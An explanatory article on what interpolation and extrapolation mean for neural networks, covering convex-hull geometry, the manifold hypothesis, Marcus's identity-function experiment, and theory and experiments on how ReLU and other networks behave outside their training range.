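# Interpolation and extrapolation in the novel outputs of advanced AI models

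## What interpolation and extrapolation mean

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples so that it can make predictions about other cases. Interpolation means, roughly, predicting between the known examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. A neural network is a model made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them, and a deep network stacks those units in many layers. Researchers have argued since the late 1990s over whether neural networks interpolate or extrapolate. The argument, which used to be about past tenses and handwritten digits, is now also about new science and mathematics, because language models, which are deep networks trained to predict text, have begun to produce previously unknown results. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.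 Whether such a result fills a gap between things people had already written or goes beyond them depends a good deal on how the two terms are defined.

### A falling stone

Suppose someone drops a stone and records how far it has fallen after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds: 5, 20, 45 and 80 metres, rounded and ignoring air resistance. These four pairs are the training data. Fitting a model means choosing a type of formula and adjusting its numbers until it comes close to the pairs. The best-fitting straight line is 25*t* − 25, where *t* is the time in seconds. To test the line on cases not used in the fitting, the experimenter takes three more measurements, at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. These are the test data. The line's predictions are off by 1.25, 6.25 and 1.25 metres.

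A more flexible formula, 5*t*² + (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4), fits the data better than the line. It passes exactly through all four training points, because its second part is zero at each of them, and it misses every test point by less than a metre. At 10 seconds, the stone has fallen 500 metres, but the line predicts 225 and the flexible curve predicts 3,524. The flexible curve is therefore much less accurate than the line at 10 seconds, which is outside the measured range, even though it fits both the training data and the test data better.

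Real projects usually hold back a third set of data, which François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls validation data. Developers use it to choose settings and save the test data for a final check, because each choice based on a score leaks some information about the data used for scoring into the model.

### Five meanings

Ruis, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quotes David Hume's remark that when a controversy never ends, one may presume "that there is some ambiguity in the expression". That seems true of the debate over interpolation and extrapolation. The terms are used with at least five meanings, and people switch between them in the middle of an argument.

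The geometric meaning has an exact definition. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all; in two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. A point **x** lies in the hull of the training points **x**₁, …, **x**ₙ if

**x** = λ₁**x**₁ + … + λₙ**x**ₙ, with every λ at least 0 and all the λs adding up to 1.

A prediction at **x** is interpolation if **x** is a weighted average of training points. Ruis uses the example of a square with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). A prediction at (1.5, 1.5) is interpolation because that point is the equally weighted average of the four corners. A prediction at (2.5, 2) is extrapolation because no weighted average of the corners equals that point. For the stone, the hull is the stretch from 1 to 4 seconds. Hulls are less intuitive in hundreds of dimensions, and Balestriero,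 Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that practically every prediction on such data is extrapolation in this sense.

Confusingly, researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it reproduces its training labels exactly. Zero-error fitting is a clearer name for this. The flexible stone curve does it and the straight line does not. Fitting the old cases exactly doesn't show how a model will behave on a new one. Chollet's textbook demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the labels are shuffled so that they no longer relate to the images, a small network trained on the result still reduces its error on the training data, but its error on the validation data never improves. *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, explains that if deep networks can fit arbitrary labels even on large datasets, then the traditional generalization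 bounds, which are based on how much a class of models can fit, cannot explain why the same networks do well on new data.

Chollet's own explanation adds another meaning of interpolation. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 255, and almost every combination of those numbers looks like static. The images that look like digits occupy a tiny, orderly part of the space of possible images. Chollet takes that part to be a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions, along which one digit can morph into another through images that all still look more or less handwritten. Interpolation in the manifold sense is prediction for a point on this surface with training examples nearby. However, nobody can describe the surface exactly. *Deep Learning with Python* extends the hypothesis to faces, voices and natural language, but nobody knows what the surface would be for mathematical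 proofs.

People who use models in practice tend to ask whether new cases come from the same source as the training or test cases. When they don't, the change is called distribution shift. If the stone is dropped on the Moon and timed for 2.5 seconds, the time is well inside the measured range, but the stone falls about 5 metres and both models predict more than 30. Chollet's example, in the chapter on the future of AI in *Deep Learning with Python*, is a leopard-print sofa, which a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs will classify as a leopard.

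A mathematician who asks whether a proof is "just interpolation" is usually asking about recombination rather than any of this. Recombination produces something new from known parts or methods, whereas a new concept is an object, definition or theory that earlier work did not contain and that later work can use. Évariste Galois's groups, from around 1830, are a fair example of a new concept. The word "just" may undervalue recombination. Chollet, who has doubts about what plain networks can do, describes intelligence itself as extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them on the fly, which would make good recombination a large part of thinking.

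Labelling the same image can be interpolation in one of these senses and extrapolation in another. The pixel-by-pixel average of a 3 and an 8 from the training set lies inside the hull because it is a weighted average of two training points, so labelling it is interpolation in the hull sense. But such an average is usually not a valid digit, as Chollet points out in his textbook. When it isn't, it lies off the manifold and nobody's handwriting would have produced it, so labelling it is extrapolation in the manifold sense and also a case of distribution shift. A new 8 from one of the original writers comes from the same source as the training data and lies on the manifold, but it probably falls outside the hull.

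### Marcus and the even numbers

The dispute began in psychology. In the 1990s many researchers hoped that neural networks could account for language and reasoning without mental rules that operate on symbols. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the popular networks of the day could not, because people extend rules to arbitrary new items, while these networks extended them only inside what he called the training space. If every input is described as a list of yes-or-no features, a new input is inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, and outside it otherwise. Marcus called generalising inside that space interpolation and generalising outside it extrapolation.

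His test case was the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*, a very simple rule that returns its input unchanged. He wrote numbers as ten binary digits and gave each digit its own input and output unit, with ten more units in between. The network learned to reproduce all 1,024 possible inputs when he trained it on all of them, but when he trained it only on even numbers, it failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had a 1 in the last place, and the network always put a 0 there. Changing the learning rate, the number of units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

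Marcus, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), retold the experiment with small numbers. Here the training set contains 2, 4, 8 and 12:

| Input | In binary | In the training set? | In the training space? | In the convex hull? | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1100 | yes | yes | yes | 12 |
| 6 | 0110 | no | yes | no | 6 |
| 14 | 1110 | no | yes | no | 14 |
| 15 | 1111 | no | no | no | 14 |

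In the hull column, every number missing from the training set is outside the hull, because a string of binary digits is a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners. This includes 6 and 14, which the network got right. Marcus's boundary encloses more than the hull, and in this experiment it is the one that separates success from failure.

The cause lies in the training procedure, back-propagation, which corrects each connection a little after every example. The size of the correction includes, as a factor, the activity of the unit from which the connection starts. The last input unit was always at 0, so its connections never moved from their random starting values. On the output side, the correction is

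learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit,

and the errors of the other output units do not appear in it. The last output unit had a target of 0 in every single example, so training pushed it towards 0 and nothing else. Whatever the other nine columns had picked up about copying had no route to the tenth. Familiarity with the digit did not help either. Marcus trained a network on identity with all numbers, odd ones included, then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers, and the reversal did not carry over to the odd ones.

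Marcus granted that the network's answer is a perfectly reasonable induction. In the training data the chance of a final 1 is exactly zero, and "copy everything" fits the examples no better than "copy everything except the last digit, and write 0 there". His point was that people nearly always choose the first rule. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), shows that the result also depends on how the numbers are encoded. If a single unit represents the whole number and has a single connection to a single output, training can only set one multiplier. A few even numbers set it to 1, and the network then copies odd numbers too. The number 7 is outside the training space of the even numbers in binary, but halfway between 6 and 8 on the number line. So whether a case is inside or outside depends on its encoding, and this is also true of the hull.

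The mathematical argument covers networks in which training adjusts each connection independently. Marcus conceded in 2018 that convolution, which applies the same connections at every position of an image, solves one class of problems similar to identity. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also share connections across positions, so the argument does not apply to them without changes. In 2018, Marcus still held that deep learning had no general way of generalising outside the training space and needed other tools alongside it.

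### Chollet and the crumpled paper

Chollet reached a similar conclusion from geometry. In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), an essay on the Keras blog, he described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations. He compared the training data to a crumpled sheet of paper that each layer flattens a little. From this he inferred that a network is capable only of "local generalization", meaning that it needs a dense sampling of examples and its outputs stop making sense when inputs differ even slightly from them. To land a rocket on the Moon, he argued, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed very few. The essay does not use the word "interpolation", but his textbook says that deep networks generalise "via interpolation on a manifold".

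The essay's claim that deep learning could not do anything that requires reasoning, including programming, however much data it was given, has aged badly. It is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which at first ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. Chollet has since revised his view. In the textbook's chapter on the future of AI, which covers developments up to 2025, he still holds that a network on its own only interpolates, but he thinks systems that search or retrain while working on a problem can do more. He finds "signs of genuine fluid intelligence" in one such system, OpenAI's o3 from December 2024.

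The evidence for this came from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that Chollet designed so that memorised solutions would not help. Scores have kept rising. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, put that model at 62.7% in September 2026 on the newest version, which places a system in an interactive environment without stating the rules or a goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor had reached 100% by December with a special test set-up. These results don't refute the claim about bare networks, but they make it less informative about the systems people now use, in which a network is one component and a search or a checker may be another.

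### How far a record reaches

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation matters to anyone who relies on a model because it affects how far they can trust it. A model's record of accuracy covers only the cases it was tested on. Chollet's textbook says that test data should be as similar as possible to the data the model will be used on, and the value of a test score depends on that similarity. Marcus's network would have passed its test, as the flexible stone curve did, if he had tested it only on unseen even numbers like 6 and 14. It would still have been wrong on every odd number, which is half of all possible inputs.

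A model's record hardly matters when someone can check an output directly, by working through a proof or timing another stone. But people mostly want predictions for cases that nobody has checked, and then they have little besides the record to go on. They need to know whether the record covers the new case. The averaged digit is covered if the boundary is the hull but not if it is the manifold, and whether 7 is covered depends on how it is written.

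## The geometric argument that almost every prediction is extrapolation

A new case lies in the convex hull of the training data if it is a weighted average of training cases. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this by computer on three standard image collections and found that hardly any test images were inside the hull. They were arguing against a common belief that deep networks work well because they interpolate correctly between training examples. They claim that interpolation "almost surely never happens" on data with more than 100 dimensions, where the dimension is the number of values that describe each example. An MNIST digit has 784. They conclude that the networks in use must be extrapolating, and that extrapolation is no sign of poor performance, since these networks perform very well.

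### Why new points miss the hull

Suppose a doctor measures the heights of 100 people picked at random. The chance that the next person is shorter or taller than all of them, and so outside their range, is 2 in 101. If the doctor instead takes 100 independent measurements of each person, the chance that the next person is within range on all of them is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. Falling inside the convex hull is less likely still, because a single weighted average of the 100 people has to match the next person on every measurement. In this example the hull contains practically nobody, because enclosing any volume in 100 dimensions takes at least 101 points, just as enclosing an area on a sheet of paper takes at least three.

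For larger datasets, Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi published in 1988. It concerns points that fall at random, with uniform density, in a ball of *d* dimensions. In the 2021 paper's wording, as *d* grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of *N* earlier ones tends to 1 if *N* is above

2^(*d*/2) / *d*

and to 0 if *N* is below it. The threshold is about 1,100 points for *d* = 30 and about 10¹³ for *d* = 100.

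This misreads the theorem, and the numbers are much too low. Bárány and Füredi asked when all *N* points are corners of their own hull, meaning that none lies inside the hull of the others. The probability of this tends to 1 while *N* stays slightly below 2^(*d*/2), and to 0 once *N* is well above it. When the probability is close to 0, at least one of an enormous number of points almost certainly lies inside the hull of the others, but that doesn't mean nearly every new point would.

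A short argument from convex geometry gives a better idea of the size of the hull. Take a ball of radius 1, and for each data point **x**ᵢ draw a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to **x**ᵢ. Let **y** be any point in the hull, so that **y** = λ₁**x**₁ + … + λₙ**x**ₙ. Multiplying both sides by **y** (adding up the products of matching coordinates) gives

**y**·**y** = λ₁(**y**·**x**₁) + … + λₙ(**y**·**x**ₙ).

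The right-hand side is a weighted average, so at least one of the products **y**·**x**ᵢ is as large as **y**·**y**. This is the condition for **y** to lie in the small ball belonging to **x**ᵢ, so the small balls cover the hull. Each has a radius of at most ½ and takes up at most 1/2^*d* of the big ball. A new random point therefore falls inside the hull with probability at most *N*/2^*d*.

With 1,100 points in 30 dimensions, that is about one in a million. An even chance would take at least 540 million points in 30 dimensions and at least 6 × 10²⁹ in 100. The argument also explains where 2^(*d*/2) comes from. Any of the *N* points could lie inside the hull of the others, so the probability that at least one does is at most *N* × *N*/2^*d*, which stays small until *N* gets close to 2^(*d*/2).

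These figures are only lower limits. In *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) found that the number of points needed for the hull to fill a share e^(−*x*) of the ball grows like (*d*/2*x*)^(*d*/2), which is faster than exponential in the dimension *d*. If that formula were already accurate at 30 dimensions, it would take about 10²⁰ points to give a new point an even chance of falling inside the hull.

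Points in a ball are a hard case because in many dimensions nearly all of them lie close to the surface. Gaussian (bell-shaped) data need fewer points. In *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022) proved a more general threshold, which for Gaussian data is about e^(*d*/2) points, or 3.3 million in 30 dimensions. This formula is rough when *d* is small, and the one in the 2021 paper is much worse. For seven dimensions, the 2021 formula gives fewer than two points, whereas Ruis, who reproduced the paper's simulations with Gaussian data, puts the number for an even chance at about 250.

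The misreading makes the case for extrapolation look weaker than it is, since the true thresholds are all higher. The exponential growth also holds for a large family of distributions called log-concave, which includes Gaussian data and uniform data in any convex shape. Mathematicians already knew that with fewer than e^(*cd*) points, where *c* is a fixed constant, nearly every new point falls outside the hull for every such distribution. Giannopoulos and Tziotziou (2025), in *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures*, showed that e^(*Cd* ln *d*) points, where *C* is another constant, are always enough for nearly every new point to fall inside. But a log-concave distribution has a single peak and no gaps or bends, and photographs of cats and lorries are unlikely to be distributed that way, so the case for real data has to come from experiments.

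### Which dimension counts

One objection is that images do not fill the space of possible pixel values. If they lie on a manifold of few dimensions, the number of pixels may not matter, and new images may often fall inside the convex hull of the training data.

Balestriero and colleagues answer it by separating three numbers. The first is the number of values in each example. The second is the dimension of the manifold itself, which is 1 for a curve, however much it winds. The third, which they call *d*\*, is the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions) that contains all the data. The three numbers are 3, 1 and 2 for a circle drawn on a flat sheet of paper in a room, and 3, 1 and 3 for a coiled spring in the same room.

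They then estimated the probabilities of landing in the hull, using 500,000 simulated trials for each. When they placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in spaces of five, six and seven dimensions, the number of points needed for a given probability stayed the same. When they took data from a curve that winds through more and more dimensions, the number rose exponentially, much as it did for Gaussian data that fill the space, even though the curve itself was always one-dimensional.

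The reason is that averages of points on a curved shape usually lie off the shape. The average of two points on a coiled spring, for example, is usually in the empty space between the coils, and the averages of many such points spread through all three dimensions. A new point is in the hull only if one set of weights reproduces every coordinate, and each dimension of the flat space adds another equation that the weights must satisfy. Dimensions that the data do not use add no further constraint. Storing every MNIST digit twice, side by side, would give each example 1,568 values instead of 784, but any weights that reproduced the first copy would also reproduce the second.

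So a low-dimensional manifold does not help unless it is also nearly flat.

### Photographs and features

The researchers tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. CIFAR consists of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs, with 150,528 values per image in these tests. They took a patch of a few pixels from the centre of each image and enlarged it in steps, up to 147 values. At each size, they measured the share of test patches that lay in the hull of the training patches. They repeated the test with whole images that were blurred and shrunk. In both versions, the share fell exponentially for all three collections as the number of values grew, and it was negligible long before the images were complete. The largest patches held 19% of the values in an MNIST digit and less than 1% of those in an ImageNet photograph.

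The share of test images inside the hull cannot rise as the patches grow. Weights that reproduce a large patch also reproduce every smaller patch within it, so a test image that is outside the hull on its central pixels stays outside when the rest of the picture is added. The share fell at different speeds in different collections. The paper attributes this to *d*\*, because a patch of an ImageNet photograph varies in fewer independent directions than a patch of the same size from MNIST.

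Pixels may be the wrong place to look, though. A network turns an image into a series of new lists of numbers, called features, and makes its final decision from the last of them. If training arranged the features so that new images fell between old ones, the network could still be interpolating where it matters. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, a widely used image network that produces 512 features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and measured the share of test images in the hull. For comparison, they repeated the test with an untrained ResNet18 and with a random projection, which simply mixes the pixel values with random weights. These are the percentages inside the hull:

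| Images | Source of the numbers | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | trained ResNet18 | 90 | 26 | 1 |
| ImageNet | untrained ResNet18 | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | random projection | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| CIFAR | trained ResNet18 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | trained ResNet18 | 95 | 52 | 14 |

The ImageNet rows are based on a million training images. By the paper's threshold, about 1,100 would be enough to put nearly every test image inside the hull at 30 dimensions, so the paper's table contradicts its wording of the theorem. The Gaussian threshold of 3.3 million fits the table much better. As with the patches, adding features can move images out of the hull but not into it, so with all 512 features, at most 1% of the ImageNet test images can be inside.

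The share of test images in the hull is almost the same for the untrained network as for the trained one. In 30 dimensions, the share is higher for the random projection than for either network. Training makes the features useful for recognising objects, but it does not bring new images into the hull of the training images.

Pictures of such data easily give the opposite impression because they are flat. The paper demonstrated this with the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others. In two-dimensional plots of the corners, made with eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data, many corners appeared to be surrounded by others.

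### How far outside the test images lie

A point can be outside the hull by a hair's breadth or by a long way. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distance. For each test image **x**, a program searched for the weights that minimise

|**x** − (λ₁**x**₁ + … + λₙ**x**ₙ)|², with every λ at least 0 and all the λs adding up to 1.

The best weights give the blend of training images closest to **x**, and the distance between that blend and **x** is the distance from **x** to the hull. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-category version of CIFAR, was outside the hull.

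In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull in straight-line distance, where a unit is one step of brightness in one colour of one pixel. The hull's diameter, the largest distance between any two training images, was 13,621 units, so the farthest test image was about 26% of a diameter away (Yousefzadeh gives 27%). Two training images were 4,838 units apart on average, and the closest pair were 701 apart. The gap is therefore too large to dismiss as noise, but modest for this dataset. Random points in the same space lie much farther from the hull of the other random points.

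When Yousefzadeh subtracted the closest blend of training images from a test image, the difference had to do with the object in the picture rather than with stray specks. A blend (of 26 training images in one example) can get the general layout right and still miss what makes the particular object recognisable. The closest blend was still considerably nearer to the test image than the closest single training image was. Earlier work by Yousefzadeh and Huang suggests that an image's distance from a hull can be informative. They reduced the MNIST digits to 100 values each and computed the distance from each test digit to ten separate hulls, one for the training 0s, one for the 1s and so on. Although the test digits were outside the hulls, these distances were enough to predict the right label for more than 98.5% of them.

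Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, outside the hull but within the scope of the training data, from extrapolation beyond that scope. A network trained on photographs of cats extrapolates moderately when it labels a new cat, while a CIFAR-10 network that confidently labels a handwritten digit as a cat extrapolates beyond its scope. The distinction is sensible, but both kinds of extrapolation occur outside the hull, so the hull cannot separate them. Yousefzadeh concedes that distances between pixels are not always meaningful, since a new background moves a picture of a cat a long way without changing the animal, and leaves open where the scope ends. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) builds scope into an exact definition of extrapolation, but someone must still specify the scope of a given model.

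One finding hints that distance from the hull is related to where deep learning is useful. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that the extent of extrapolation is negligible in tasks where deep learning has no advantage over simple models. Perhaps deep networks are useful because they handle the region just outside the hull well. But those tasks may just have fewer dimensions, which would by itself put more test cases inside the hull. A comparison between tasks also doesn't show which cases within a task are risky.

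### Points on a circle

A much simpler dataset shows how little it can mean to be outside the hull. Place 100 training points at equal distances round a circle of radius 1. Their hull is a polygon with 100 corners. Any new point on the circle is outside it, unless it coincides with one of the training points, because the sides of the polygon cut slightly inside the circle. The new point that is farthest out lies halfway between two neighbours, and its distance from the polygon is

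1 − cos(π/100) ≈ 0.0005.

With 1,000 points, the largest gap shrinks to about 0.000005, but every new point is still outside the hull. No finite number of training points changes this, even though the circle lies in a plane and *d*\* is only 2. The same is true of points on the surface of a ball in any number of dimensions. For Gaussian data in a plane, however, about ten points give an even chance that a new point falls inside the hull. Whether a new point falls inside therefore depends on the shape of the data as well as on *d*\*.

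Suppose the circle is a colour wheel and the model has to name the hue at each point. The hull test then gets two cases the wrong way round. A new shade between two neighbouring oranges is easy to name because it differs from both by less than four degrees, but the test classifies it as extrapolation. The test classifies a prediction at the centre of the wheel as interpolation because the centre is the equally weighted average of all 100 points. But the centre is grey, so it has no hue to name, and no other point on the wheel is as far from its nearest training point.

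### The manifold reply

People who think networks interpolate on a manifold would say that the colour wheel is the normal situation. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet distinguishes interpolation on the manifold from averaging in the surrounding space. On this account, a new image counts as interpolation if it has training images close to it along the surface, even if it is not a weighted average of them. The surface a network uses is an approximation that it learns gradually during training, as its smooth curve comes to resemble the structure in the data.

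Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this kind of argument and answered it with the table of ResNet18 features. They reason that if the network interpolates in a space it has learned, new images should be inside the hull in that space, but they are not. Yousefzadeh makes the same argument with a larger ResNet layer. In a CIFAR-10 network, all test images were outside the hull both in a layer with 4,096 features and in the last 64 features before the decision.

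This answer rules out one version of the manifold view. If a network completely flattened Chollet's crumpled sheet and left the data densely spread over a few dimensions, new images would fall inside the hull of the training images, except near the edges. The measurements show that these networks' features are not like that. But the networks may only partly flatten the sheet, and a test image can still lie close to training images along a surface that remains curved, as every new point on the colour wheel lies close to old points along the circle. Feature-space hulls cannot rule this out because, like pixel-space hulls, they consist of straight-line averages.

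A better objection to the manifold reply is that Chollet's dense sampling would take too much data. On a manifold with *k* dimensions, ten examples along each direction make 10^*k* examples. The 60,000 training images of MNIST would provide that density only if the manifold of handwritten digits had fewer than five dimensions. Slant, stroke width and size already account for three, and the various ways of drawing a 2 or a 7 add more. A manifold with 20 dimensions would need 10²⁰ examples, more than any image collection holds. The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with *k*, just as Balestriero and colleagues found that it grows exponentially with *d*\* for the hull.

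Defenders of the manifold view can reply that some directions matter less than others, or that a network's layout builds in part of the structure, so that it needs fewer examples. Chollet says something like the latter when he notes that successful networks tend to mirror the shape of the information they process. Both replies seem reasonable, but they weaken the claim. If a network's predictions depend heavily on its built-in structure, "filling in between examples" no longer fully describes how it makes them. And as long as nobody can measure where the manifold runs, it is hard to say what result would count against the view, whereas checking whether a point lies inside the hull gives a definite, though often unhelpful, answer.

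### Easy cases, hard cases and the same verdict

Checking whether an image is outside the hull does little to separate easy cases from hard ones, because nearly all images are outside. With all 512 features, at least 99% of the ImageNet test images are outside, including both photographs that ResNet18 labels correctly and photographs that it gets wrong. A leopard-print sofa and an ordinary sofa are almost certainly both outside too. When data have only a few dimensions, as with the falling stone, some cases are inside the hull and others are not, and statisticians do use the hull as a warning there.

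The result can be even less informative for written text. Language models receive text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each token is written as a row of 0s with a single 1 that marks its place in the vocabulary, every text of a given length is a string of 0s and 1s, like the binary numbers in Marcus's experiment. No such string is a weighted average of others. Any text that is not in the training data is therefore outside the hull, whether it is a proof of an old conjecture or a familiar shopping list with two items swapped, so being outside the hull is no evidence that a proof is original.

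The test images in these experiments came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show how networks handle distribution shift. Testing that would require comparing their accuracy on shifted and unshifted cases, and nearly all the cases in both groups would be outside the hull. The geometric argument therefore gives no reason to expect networks either to cope with cases from a new source or to fail on them. Balestriero and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that the field needs a geometric definition of extrapolation that goes along with actual performance.

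Such a definition may have to include the model, because the hull depends only on the data. For the stone, every curve of the form

5*t*² + *c*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)(*t* − 4)

passes through all four training points, whatever the value of *c*. With *c* = 0.1, the curve is never more than 10 centimetres off between 1 and 4 seconds, but at 10 seconds it is 302 metres off. With *c* = 0, it is right everywhere. Yousefzadeh's 2022 paper generalises from examples of this kind. A model needs more parameters than it takes to fit the data, because otherwise nobody can change its behaviour outside the hull without spoiling the fit inside. But the extra parameters allow infinitely many continuations, and the training procedure selects one of them. The time of 10 seconds is equally far outside the hull for every value of *c*, so the success of a prediction there depends on which continuation training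 selects.

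## What theory says networks do outside their training data

The curves that fit all four measurements of the falling stone diverge after 4 seconds. More measurements between 1 and 4 seconds would not identify the right curve, because many curves would fit those too. *BEACONS* (2026), a paper on solving the equations of physics with neural networks, notes that infinitely many functions agree on any given region and differ arbitrarily outside it. Accurate extrapolation far from the data is therefore, in a trivial sense, impossible. A network still returns a number for any input. Where there are no data, that number depends on an assumption, which may come from the network's designers or from the training procedure.

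### Two curves that fit equally well

Held-back test data seem a natural way to find out whether the assumption is right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, showed how little such data can help if they come from the same range as the training data. One of their examples compares the sine function with the polynomial

*x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 − *x*⁷/5,040 + *x*⁹/362,880.

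Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Suppose someone takes *n* measurements of one of these curves within the narrower range, with random errors of typical size σ, and the curves typically differ by ε there. No method of telling which curve it is can then guarantee a chance of success above

Φ(√*n* × ε / 2σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. For 100 measurements with errors of 0.1, and a typical difference of 0.0015, this comes to 53%, barely better than tossing a coin.

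The older "no free lunch" theorems also show that learning needs assumptions, but they consider all possible functions, including very irregular ones, and they no longer apply if we assume that the true function is smooth. That assumption doesn't help here, because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth.

In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to noisy measurements of *x*² between 1 and 2, and then to noisy measurements of 4^(*x*−1), which has the same values at both ends of that range. At *x* = 10, the true values are 100 and 262,144. All the models below had errors of about 3% or less between 1 and 2. Their average errors between 2 and 10 were very different:

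| Model | Truth is *x*² | Truth is 4^(*x*−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a power of *x* | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Assumes exponential growth | over 9,999% | 12.8% |
| Plain neural network | 85.1% | 100.0% |

Each assumption works well when it is true but fails badly otherwise. The plain network also relies on an implicit assumption, which was wrong in both cases here.

People often break ties between candidate functions by choosing the simplest, and networks may have a built-in preference for simple functions. But *x*² and 4^(*x*−1) are about equally simple, and *BEACONS* notes that simplicity is only one of many possible criteria for a correct continuation. A measurement outside the range is more useful. The two functions equal 9 and 16 at *x* = 3, so a single measurement there would decide between them, although infinitely many other candidates would remain.

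The assumption can be about how regular the true function is, rather than its whole formula. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error guarantees for polynomials and deep networks outside their training region, but how far the guarantees extend depends on that regularity, which has to be known or assumed.

### Straight on from the last bend

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input, its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a bend. Combining many ReLUs gives a graph with finitely many straight pieces, so the network's prediction follows a straight line beyond the last bend.

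In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network's predictions soon become almost straight along any direction from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero. The slope comes within ε of its final value by a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. They also tested ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

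The consequences are easy to work out for *x*². Take its exact values at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and join them with straight lines. The last piece has a slope of

(1² − 0.9²) / 0.1 = 1.9.

If the last piece continues to *x* = 3, the prediction is 1 + 1.9 × 2 = 4.8, but the true value is 9. Between 0 and 1, the fit is never off by more than 0.0025. Placing points every 0.01 cuts that maximum error a hundredfold, to 0.000025, but raises the prediction at 3 only to 4.98, and even closer spacing never raises it past 5. Denser data therefore improve an already good fit inside the range but hardly change the prediction outside it.

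How a network behaves outside its training range depends on the kind of units it uses. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on *x*² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost exactly there. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLUs common in transformers. Its predictions also grew along nearly straight lines on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

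Continuing in a straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training cases lie in every direction from the origin. When they kept one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs only one sign, errors outside the training data became much larger. ReLU networks can also extrapolate |*x*|, which consists of two straight lines, if the training range includes the corner. In general, the network must be able to represent the function, and the training data must include every bend. Rocha and colleagues point out that a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not produce the other forty-seven, although it could represent all fifty.

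Designers can also put the non-linear part of a task into the network, so that it only has to learn the linear part. To find the shortest routes on a map, a standard algorithm repeatedly applies the rule

distance to *u* = the smallest value of (distance to *v* + length of the road from *v* to *u*) over all neighbours *v*.

Choosing the smallest value is non-linear, but the sum in brackets is linear. Xu and colleagues used a graph network, which passes numbers along the links between items, and built the "smallest value" step into it. This network worked on larger maps and unfamiliar road lengths, whereas a version that added up the neighbours' contributions did not. For bodies moving under gravity, their network extrapolated better when given masses and distances already combined as in Newton's law. Most of the physics was then in the input, so it's unclear how much of the extrapolation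 the network did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable form often takes expertise in the subject.

### Back to the average

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern with images and text, where networks' predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a network trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object, that prediction is a probability of 10% for each kind. For a network that predicts a number and is trained to minimise squared error, it is the average training label. The pattern held across eight datasets, three ways of scoring errors, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

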